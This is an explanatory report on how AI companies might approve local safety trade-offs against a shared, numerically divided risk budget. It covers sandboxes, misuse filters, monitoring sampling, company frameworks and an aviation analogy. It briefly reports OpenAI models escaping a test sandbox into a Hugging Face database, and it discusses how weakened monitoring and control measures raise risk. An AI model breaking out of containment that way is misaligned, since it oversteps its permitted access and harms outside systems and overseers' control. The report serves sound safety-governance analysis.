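# Approving local safety trade-offs against a shared risk budget in AI companies

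## Why separate safety decisions need a common limit

Companies that develop advanced AI models make many decisions that affect safety, most of them small. A team slightly loosens the restrictions on a test environment, or drops a check that costs too much to run, and the chance of a serious accident or misuse goes up slightly. Different teams make these decisions at different times, usually for decent reasons, but people outside the company bear the combined risk. A shared risk budget is one proposed way to manage it. The company sets a limit on the total risk it will accept, and teams may approve their own changes as long as the combined risk from all approved changes stays within that limit.

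### Four ordinary decisions

An evaluation team measures what a new model can do before anyone relies on it. It normally runs the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes as the company's way of containing models during research. But a model that needs to download a software package will fail a test without a connection, and the team will then underrate it. So the head of evaluations, who would normally make this decision, allows network access for the test. This makes the measurement more accurate, which improves safety, but it also creates a small chance that the model reaches something outside the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI models did this in July 2026, when they broke into a database of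 the AI company Hugging Face.

Misuse filters block requests or answers that could help someone do serious harm, but they also block honest work. A security firm testing a client's defences, for example, asks many of the same questions as an attacker. A product manager, probably with the misuse team's agreement, might therefore loosen the filter for customers whose identity and business the company has checked. Those customers get a tool that works, and the company keeps them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists filters and know-your-customer checks side by side as safeguards. Loosening the filter means relying more on the identity check. If a thief takes over a trusted account, that check gives no further protection, and the filter is already looser.

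Developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack-related abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An engineering director will want the whole department to have such a model, because the work goes faster and more people find its faults before customers do. But each extra user adds an account that could be stolen and a person who might abuse the access. The worry is greater for the versions without public guardrails that researchers often use in evaluations, as Transformer notes.

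In the last example, a company has a second AI model read the records of what its main model does inside the company and flag anything suspicious. Reading every record takes computing power that researchers would like to use. The infrastructure team proposes reading one record in five, which would immediately free most of that capacity but lose the chance to notice trouble in the other four. Monitoring may also be the reason the other decisions looked safe, since the head of evaluations allowed the connection on the understanding that the model was being monitored.

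The job titles here are educated guesses. Companies say a fair amount about how they release models to the public but much less about how they decide on internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers suspect formal arrangements for internal decisions are largely missing.

### Tolerance, budget and threshold

A company's *risk tolerance* is the highest total level of risk it has said it will accept, for a stated kind of harm and a stated period. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, defines the term more loosely as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and lets each organisation choose its own level. Campos and colleagues want risk tolerance expressed numerically where possible, as a probability and a severity per unit of time.

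The *risk budget* is the risk tolerance treated as a quantity that decisions use up. Campos and colleagues describe developers as having permission to "spend" risk up to the tolerance. An *allocation* is the part of the budget that the company assigns to one team or activity. Only *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, counts against the budget. For example, a network connection that would be reckless without restrictions may add very little risk if the sandbox can reach only three approved addresses.

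A *local approval* is a decision by a team with delegated authority to accept a change that affects safety. An *exception* is temporary permission to depart from a safety requirement. For example, if a company requires evaluations to run offline, allowing one test two weeks of network access is an exception. A permanently looser filter for trusted customers keeps drawing from the risk budget for as long as it stays in place.

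A threshold applies to each change separately, so ten changes can each fall just short of it without affecting how the next one is assessed, whereas a budget counts their combined effect. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, shows how this works in software operations. It describes an online service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so if a million requests arrive in four weeks, the service may fail on 1,000 of them. One major outage or a hundred minor faults can use up that budget. Once the service exceeds it, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target.

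The analogy has a serious flaw. Google can count failed requests after they happen, and a dropped request in a mobile game does little harm. An AI company can't wait to count catastrophes and then adjust, so it has to estimate in advance how much each decision adds to the chance of an event that has perhaps never occurred, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

### Twenty small approvals

A fictional company measures risk in points, where one point is a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophic event. It uses the scale of harm in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is more than 50 deaths, or 1 billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The company accepts at most 10 points a year, or a 0.1% yearly chance of such an event. This limit is invented for the example.

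Over some months, teams at the fictional company approve twenty changes of the kinds described above. Each adds half a point, a chance of one in 20,000 per year, and all of them stay in force. Any one of them would strike a sensible reviewer as minor. Together they come to

20 × 0.5 points = 10 points = 0.1% per year,

which is the whole budget. Nothing remains for the risk that the fictional company was running before the first of the twenty. Simple addition is accurate enough at this size as long as the risks are independent: the exact chance that at least one of twenty such events occurs is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)²⁰, or 0.09995%. Where several changes rely on the same safeguard, the sum can be far too low, because a cut in monitoring raises the risk of every earlier change that counted on it.

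Suppose a team proposes a twenty-first change, the same size as the first and backed by equally good evidence. It would bring the total to 10.5 points and break the limit. Nobody could discover this by studying that change alone, because the total depends on the other twenty. A limit on the size of each change would not prevent this either. If the fictional company let teams approve anything under one point, all twenty changes would pass, but so would forty, which would add up to double the risk tolerance.

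### Why one committee cannot review everything

Sending every such decision to one body would let it see them all, but might leave it little time for each. Banks and insurers have tried something close to this with changes to their computer systems. King reports in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* that the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, examined more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019. The average firm made 35,000 changes, or about 140 every working day. A committee sitting for eight hours a day would have roughly three and a half minutes for each.

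AI companies would not need to treat every software change as a safety decision, so their count would be lower, though nobody has published by how much. Volume is also not the only problem. Some of the British firms relied on change advisory boards, central panels that approve proposed changes, for assurance. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and that at some firms the board had not rejected any. A high approval rate can mean that teams withdraw bad proposals before the meeting, or that the panel approves whatever it receives. The regulator questioned how effective some of the boards were. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to lead to an incident.

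DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, makes the general case for delegating approval. The researchers found that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and they found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The guidance gives two reasons that apply fairly well to AI companies. First, people far from a change may not understand its consequences. The engineer who built a sandbox knows what a new connection exposes, but a vice-president reading a summary probably does not. Second, when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are harder to check and more likely to fail. DORA recommends review by colleagues close to the work, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for the riskiest changes.

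This evidence concerns failed software releases, which are common enough to compare across firms and which a team can usually reverse within hours. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons, and a team can't count on reversing one within hours. The findings therefore support delegating routine, reversible decisions but provide little evidence about rare and permanent harm. Even for ordinary software, DORA would keep the central board for coordination between teams and for business decisions that trade speed against risk. Deciding how much total risk to accept is one of those business decisions.

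### What local review cannot see

Suppose the fictional company gives up on the committee and lets each team decide alone. The head of evaluations does not know that a product manager loosened a filter this morning, and neither has heard about the monitoring budget. NIST warns against considering AI risks in isolation and observes that people's responsibilities and awareness differ by role. Even if all the teams are competent and honest, they can together exceed the limit because none of them knows the combined risk.

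Incentives have the same effect. A team gets the whole benefit of its own change, in better measurements or lower costs, but shares the added risk with the entire company and everyone outside it, so a gain of half a point nearly always looks worthwhile to the team.

The choice of baseline can also hide the build-up of risk. Many developers judge *marginal risk*, the risk that a model or change adds to a baseline, such as what other available models already allow. If the baseline rises after every decision, each new step looks as small as the last. Ziosi and colleagues describe this "boiling frog" problem across the industry, where companies compare themselves with their own previous models or their competitors' and absolute risk can climb unnoticed. This can also happen inside one company if each team compares its proposal with last month's settings and nobody checks how far the settings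 have moved in two years.

A shared budget splits the work according to who knows what. Teams judge the changes they understand, and a central function tracks the total risk, which only it can see. The central function does not have to study every connection and filter, but it needs an honest estimate of the risk from each one.

### How companies decide at present

The risk budget for AI is mainly a proposal, supported by analogies from other fields. Campos and colleagues propose it as a way to think about a numerical tolerance, and wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, express the idea mathematically, setting limits on the risk from the datasets, hardware and models of a single AI system. This is also a research design, and its limits apply to parts of a system rather than to teams in a company.

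Published company frameworks rely mostly on overall judgement and on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers and adds safety margins. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as partly "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy. This review is central, but it covers models, one large decision at a time. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often omit how to combine separate risks into a single verdict, or leave it implicit.

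Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to the four decisions above. One of OpenAI's tiers depends on whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The answer does not change when five thousand employees can use the model instead of fifty, or when someone relaxes a filter or reads fewer records. Ziosi and colleagues make the related criticism that frameworks cover the setting in which a model runs less systematically than its abilities, which can obscure how access and configuration affect the real risk. Thresholds do give some protection, because a company whose model crosses one must have safeguards in place. A reviewer might notice those safeguards gradually weakening, but only if someone checks whether they still suffice after the model has been approved.

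Companies still have a good reason to prefer thresholds, because a developer can test whether a model completes a task but has no comparable test for whether a change adds a one-in-20,000 yearly chance of disaster. Campos and colleagues concede that linking measured abilities to quantities of risk remains difficult with current methods. The half-points in the fictional company's accounts are much more precise than anything a real team could produce today.

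## Setting the company-wide limit

The fictional company's limit is a 0.1% yearly chance of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. To set this limit, its leaders had to choose a harm, a period, a unit and a baseline, and someone needed the authority to make those choices. Changing any of them can multiply the risk that the limit permits, even if the 0.1% stays the same.

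### Which harm counts

OpenAI has published two definitions of harm with very different thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on the most serious risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this second threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

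Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten incidents that kill more than 50 people kills thousands. A company with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing such an incident then has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing one that kills thousands. If it set its limit for incidents that kill thousands but kept the number at 0.1%, its teams could take on ten times as much risk without breaking the limit. Anyone comparing two companies' limits therefore has to check first which harm each one covers.

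OpenAI's lower definition also covers only harm from a single incident. It includes one cyberattack that costs 1 billion dollars, but not a thousand unconnected frauds that cost 2 million dollars each, although together they cost twice as much. A risk budget based on this definition would leave out the frauds. That is defensible, because a company can count frequent, smaller harms as they happen, much as Google counts failed requests, but it needs a separate process for doing so.

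### The period and the unit

None of these definitions specifies a time period, so the limit needs one. A 0.1% chance per year adds up to about 1% over ten years and 3% over thirty. If a company set a separate limit for each model, the total permitted risk would grow with every release. Six models in service, each at 0.1%, come to about 0.6%. A yearly limit on the whole company stays the same however many models it runs.

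Because some harm arrives late, it makes more sense to count the chance that this year's conduct causes a catastrophe at any time, not just within the year. If thieves copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, a catastrophe might follow three years later. A company that counted only the disasters expected this year would assign almost no risk to weak security.

The fictional company can add its points because each one stands for the same chance of the same kind of event over the same year. The drawback is that an incident that kills 60 people uses as much of the budget as an equally likely one that kills 6 million. Expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed) would distinguish the two and could still be added, but the total would depend almost entirely on the probabilities that people know least about. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all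 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of killing 60 comes to 0.06. A simpler remedy is a second, stricter limit for the larger harm, with its own running total. The company might allow 10 points for incidents above 50 deaths and 1 point for incidents that kill thousands.

### Why tiers and scores do not add up

The tiers in company frameworks describe what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a model in OpenAI's Tier 1 gives help comparable to public resources, or some technical assistance with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers are in order, but the steps between them have no defined size, so a company cannot add a model's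 tier for cyberattacks to its tier for biological weapons, or subtract either from a yearly probability.

A threshold also doesn't show how close a company is to crossing it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research done by AI, and the company can meet it if automation doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. Companies at 1.2 and 1.97 are both below the threshold, but the one at 1.97 has far less time to prepare. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

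Risk matrices look more numerical. An assessor typically scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiplies the two. Suppose the fictional company used these likelihood scores:

| Score | Chance per year | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001% | below 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| 5 | above 1% | above 100 |

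Two changes that each score 2 have the same combined score as a single change that scores 4, but together they use between 0.2 and 2 points of the budget, while the single change uses at least 10 points, which is all of it. Multiplying by severity does not help, because every event here has the same severity score.

The company could still use the scores by counting each change at the top of its band. Every change scored 2 would then count as a full point, and the total would never be too low as long as the scores were right. The twenty half-point changes would count as 20 points instead of 10, so the rough scoring would leave less room in the budget for other changes. This only works if the bands have numerical edges. The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give the level of risk in words such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and nobody can add those up without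 first assigning them numbers.

### What developers publish about acceptance

OpenAI's acceptance procedure starts with evaluations for signs that a model may have reached a new tier. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or techniques may later reveal more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Reviewers then consider the scale and probability of the remaining harm and whether the safeguards are strong enough. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

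Those recorded conditions would be useful in a shared risk budget. If a model is acceptable because the company monitors it closely, a cut in monitoring is one of the conditions, and the infrastructure team proposing the cut could look it up. But the procedure doesn't define "acceptable levels" numerically, so nobody can use it to calculate how much more risk the company could accept after a model has passed.

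The *Preparedness Framework* has a comparable test: whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI applies it before deployment to models at its High threshold, and already during development to models at Critical, the threshold for entirely new kinds of threat. These thresholds can stop work even before OpenAI has settled whether a model has reached them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical for cybersecurity, it paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. However, the pause depended on one model's ability and not on the company's total risk.

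Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Including internal use matters for the everyday changes that a risk budget is meant to catch, but reviewers still have to judge what counts as sufficient.

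The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lets signatories set their own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, but they must justify them. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories may add estimates of risk but don't have to, so a company's limit need not be a probability. They must also allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

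Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on levels of capability. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* came closer to a numerical risk limit by allowing deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as dangerous questions about biological weapons. That figure measures how reliably a model refuses, so to turn it into a yearly chance of catastrophe, xAI would also have to estimate how many people ask with bad intentions, how often they try again, and how many could carry out an attack with the answer.

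### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic used to judge the risk from its own models without regard to anyone else's. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

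Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the idea that one company should meet such a standard whatever the others do. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused and the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company now lists separately what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone.

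Anthropic still assesses the absolute risk from its models in regular Risk Reports. It promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if it adds little to the industry's total, and then explains whether the benefits justify it. This makes version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy hard to use as a budget. A team that has used 9 points of a fixed 10-point tolerance has one left, but if risks are weighed against benefits, the team could justify an eleventh point, or a twentieth, with a sufficiently useful model.

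Some of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

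A company with a clear lead, or with careful rivals, therefore faces a stricter rule than one in a close race with careless rivals. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, seems to be the latest. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in mid-November, he found nothing dated later than August. More changes may follow, since IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the company's prospectus discusses policy updates meant to keep humans in control of development.

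### Absolute or marginal risk

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

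The last condition does useful work. If two companies both promise to stay more protective than the other, neither can start a slide in standards. A third company that has promised nothing can still drag both of them down, one step behind it. The condition on overall risk gives less protection than it seems to, because a company can meet it at every step while the total climbs. Suppose a company accepts ten successive changes, each of which raises risk by 10% over the level just before it. The result is

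1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original risk.

If the fictional company started at its limit of 10 points, it would end at 26. It would have stopped at 11 if it had compared the first change with the original limit.

A fixed baseline prevents this, and developers already use fixed baselines to measure what models can do. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a new model. However, OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and that baseline changes as those developers release new models.

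Marginal reasoning is still right in some cases. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, a refusal by the first company may protect nobody, provided the other model is as capable and as poorly guarded and attackers would switch to it. The argument is much weaker for accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the existence of equally capable models elsewhere did not reduce the damage, and a second company with an equally insecure sandbox would have added a second chance of a break-in. Risks of this kind add up across companies. Opening a test environment to the network or reading fewer monitoring records creates mostly this kind of risk, so a competitor's behaviour is a poor reason to approve either.

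Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the effect on the whole race. It assumes that the other developers would not slow down too, and that the good the company would do by staying in front outweighs the extra risk. Both predictions are difficult to check, and every developer has an interest in believing them about itself. Anthropic does require its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to explicitly approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, so the people under the most pressure to use the argument cannot approve it on their own.

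A shared budget could go further by requiring teams to count absolute risk from a fixed baseline and never letting them cite a competitor to justify a change. Leaders who believed that a competitor's conduct warranted more risk would have to raise the limit itself, openly and with a date. The fictional company works this way. Somebody would then have to sign a decision to go from 10 points to 26, which could otherwise happen through ten small decisions that nobody adds up.

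### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The most common objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. There are no past catastrophes to count, the technology changes between estimates, and the systems may behave differently in tests. Explaining a 2024 change to its policy, Anthropic wrote that evaluation science was not mature enough to say confidently how large a safety buffer its models needed. Past progress is also difficult to measure. By Zinner's account, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the automated-research threshold by July 2026, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. People who can't agree on how fast research went last spring, even with access to the internal figures, are unlikely to agree on whether the chance of disaster next year is one in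 20,000.

Supporters of numerical limits reply that a company accepts some level of risk when it deploys a model, whether or not it states that level. They are right, so staying silent does not avoid taking a position. An unstated tolerance can also be inconsistent. Without a common unit of risk, nobody would notice if one department spent $5 million to remove half a point of risk while another refused to spend $50,000 for the same reduction. OpenAI has already partly adopted this approach, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* has the company estimate the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control.

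But the reply shows only that a tolerance exists, not that anyone can tell whether the company is within it. Suppose every estimate at the fictional company could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The twenty changes estimated to total 10 points might then total anything from 1 to 100. A report that the company is "within its limit" would be almost meaningless as a description of the actual risk, and it could do harm if it persuaded the board to stop worrying.

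The estimates would still be useful for comparison if they were all too low by the same factor. A team that has used 4 points would still have taken twice the risk of one that has used 2. The company can see risk growing and decide where to cut it, even though it doesn't know the true level. Errors that differ from change to change are worse, because one badly underestimated change can carry more risk than nineteen others combined. Counting each change at the high end of its estimated range helps with this, as does leaving part of the budget unused.

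The company-wide limit is useful as a common unit and as a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to, provided nobody treats it as a measurement of risk. The company should also keep capability thresholds, because they can stop a dangerous model even when the probability estimates are wrong.

### Who sets the limit

Today the companies set their own acceptance criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This is normal corporate practice, but it means the people who decide how much risk the public bears also stand to gain from the product.

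A company-wide limit also covers only that company's share of the total risk. If five developers each kept to a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the public would face a chance of about 0.5% a year, or nearly 5% over a decade. No developer could tell from its own budget whether that total was tolerable. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

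Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for laws to that effect. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants authorities to be able to block a model's release, and even its training and internal use, when it poses a risk society cannot accept. He also wants them to enforce safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. On the same day, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular safety risk.

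A company can evidently slow down without a numerical limit, but its leaders are then also free to decide when to speed up again. Until a regulator sets a limit, the most a company can do is have its board set one in advance, publish it, and prevent the teams that will use the risk budget from changing it. The fictional company's board has set a limit of 10 points for the year, which only the board can change.

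## Dividing the limit among teams

A product manager deciding whether to loosen a filter needs to know how many points of the company-wide limit of 10 she may use. The fictional company therefore has to decide on what basis to divide the budget and how large each share should be.

### Teams, harms or components

If a company divides its risk budget by team, someone is responsible for each share. A director with 3 points can approve changes that use them up, and has to explain if they run out. The drawback is that a single incident can involve more than one team. A thief might get in through an employee account that one team manages and copy a model that another team guards.

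Dividing the limit by type of harm fits the way developers already test models, with separate evaluations for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, propose a similar approach in which a developer allocates its risk budget among the capabilities it is developing, each of which has its own scenarios of harm. A company focusing on coding, for example, might allocate more of its budget to AI-enabled cyberattacks. But the evaluation, product and security teams would all draw on the cyberattack allocation, and none of them would control it. A single decision can also draw on several allocations, since giving a model to another thousand employees makes most kinds of misuse slightly more likely.

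Banerjee and Raju divide the total risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. Their proposed program, CENTRY, would monitor the system's inputs and outputs and continually estimate how much of the expected harm comes from each component. One component cannot use another's unused budget. For example, if the budgets for datasets, hardware and models were 3, 3 and 4, and their risks were 4, 1 and 1, the total risk of 6 would be below the total budget of 10, but CENTRY would still step in because the datasets were over their budget.

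In their worked example, a medical assistant confidently tells a clinician, without citing a source, that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. Such answers had been rare, so the program flags this one. It rates the datasets' risk at 0.977, far above their threshold of 0.3, and the assistant then needs two approved sources to agree before it can answer with high confidence. Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers to show the mechanics and have not tested the program on a large AI system. They also treat the total as only approximately the sum of its parts, because harm from interactions between components has to be assigned to one component or another. Human oversight and the setting in which a model runs enter the total only indirectly, although a looser filter or a wider rollout changes those things.

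The fictional company divides its budget by activity and puts one director in charge of each activity. The directors also break down their shares by type of harm, so that the company can add up its cyber risk across all activities. This breakdown is for information, and only the activity's share limits what a director may approve.

### How large each share should be

Equal shares are the simplest choice. They need no data, and nobody can lobby for more. But they ignore differences between activities, and a department could double its share by splitting in two.

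Campos and colleagues would set the shares with expert advice on the expected benefit of each capability, the company's strategic priorities and the intended focus of the model. It makes sense to accept more risk where the benefit is greater, but the teams asking for points would supply most of the benefit estimates. A product with a revenue forecast would also tend to beat a safety evaluation, because the evaluation's main benefit is preventing a disaster, which is hard to forecast.

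The company could instead look at what it costs to reduce risk. Suppose that under the fictional company's plans for the year, internal and external deployment would each carry 4 points, and that together they may carry only 5. The company has to remove 3 points, at these prices:

| | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
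| External deployment | $3 million | $9 million | $9 million |

Taking 1.5 points from each would cost $9 million. Taking the three cheapest points, two from internal deployment and one from external, would cost $5 million and leave shares of 2 and 3. The method depends on directors reporting prices honestly, and a director who wants to keep more points has a reason to exaggerate. If the prices include the benefit the company loses by cancelling or shrinking an activity, the method also accounts for the benefits that Campos and colleagues want to consider.

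The fictional company uses such prices as a starting point and settles on this division:

| Activity | Points | Chance per year | A decision that would use points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | 2 | 0.02% | Network access for a test |
| Internal deployment | 2 | 0.02% | A new model for a whole department |
| External deployment | 3 | 0.03% | A looser filter for trusted customers |
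| Protection of model weights | 1 | 0.01% | An extra storage site for the weights |
| Reserve | 2 | 0.02% | None in advance |
| Total | 10 | 0.1% | |

Protection of model weights gets only 1 point because the company can't recall a stolen copy and is willing to pay more to prevent theft. The infrastructure team has no share of its own. If it reads fewer monitoring records, the extra risk counts against the activities the monitoring protects.

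Each share has to cover both the activity's existing risk and the risk added by new changes. Even if the existing risk were zero, the four activities' shares would together cover only sixteen changes of half a point each. The teams approved twenty when nobody was tracking the total.

### Why the shares can be added

For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term can't be negative, so the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This rule, called the union bound, holds for any number of events, however they are related.

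The fictional company's four activities have 8 points in total, or 0.08% a year. If their catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 0.07998%. If they overlapped as much as their different probabilities allow, it would be 0.03%, the largest single share. The chance can't exceed 0.08% however the catastrophes are related. Similarly, the sum of the twenty half-point changes was almost exact because they were independent, and it would have been an upper limit even if they weren't.

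Banerjee and Raju use this rule in one of their proofs. They cap the chance that each component exceeds its budget at each step, so the chance that any component does so over the whole period is at most the sum of the caps. To apply the result, a company would have to know how often the program rates a component safe when its real risk is over budget, which nobody has measured for a deployed system.

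The rule also depends on the accuracy of the separate estimates. Suppose the director of internal deployment estimates 2 points, assuming that a second model checks every record. The infrastructure team then cuts this to one record in five, and the real chance rises to 4 points. The four estimated shares still add up to 8, but the true sum is 10, so the reserve has been used up without anyone deciding to use it. Each estimate has to reflect how the company actually runs, including other teams' changes.

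### From points to thresholds

Directors cannot observe a 0.03% chance of catastrophe, so the company must translate each allocation into something a team can measure. Campos and colleagues propose two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the protection, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get around a model's safeguards. The company sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another.

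In one invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires level 3 on a scale of protection against theft. The score threshold and the protection level are together supposed to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold depend on one another, so any two determine the third. Suppose the fictional company gives 1 of its external deployment points to cyberattacks. It expects 20 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and thinks each has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe if the model helps. If *x* is the fraction of attempts that get past the safeguards, the company needs

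20 × 0.001 × *x* ≤ 0.0001,

so the safeguards may let through at most 1 attempt in 200. If a more capable model doubles the chance of catastrophe per attempt, they may let through only 1 in 400. Halving the allocation has the same effect. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, Campos and colleagues want development put on hold until they can. They expect this to matter often, because developers have few protections against the most serious risks and can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

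The weak point is the source of the 20 attempts and the 0.1%. Campos and colleagues would rely on structured surveys. They might ask experts which task a model must be able to do before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Nobody can yet prove the link between these measurements and the actual risk, so a team could meet every threshold while using several times its allocation. The thresholds are still useful because a director can check them every week and, when one fails, she knows which safeguard to repair.

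### How aviation divided its limit

Aircraft certification has used a divided limit for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, traces it to British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that on Concorde these hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

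To check that total directly, someone would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials considered onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning system failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. They gave each condition an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

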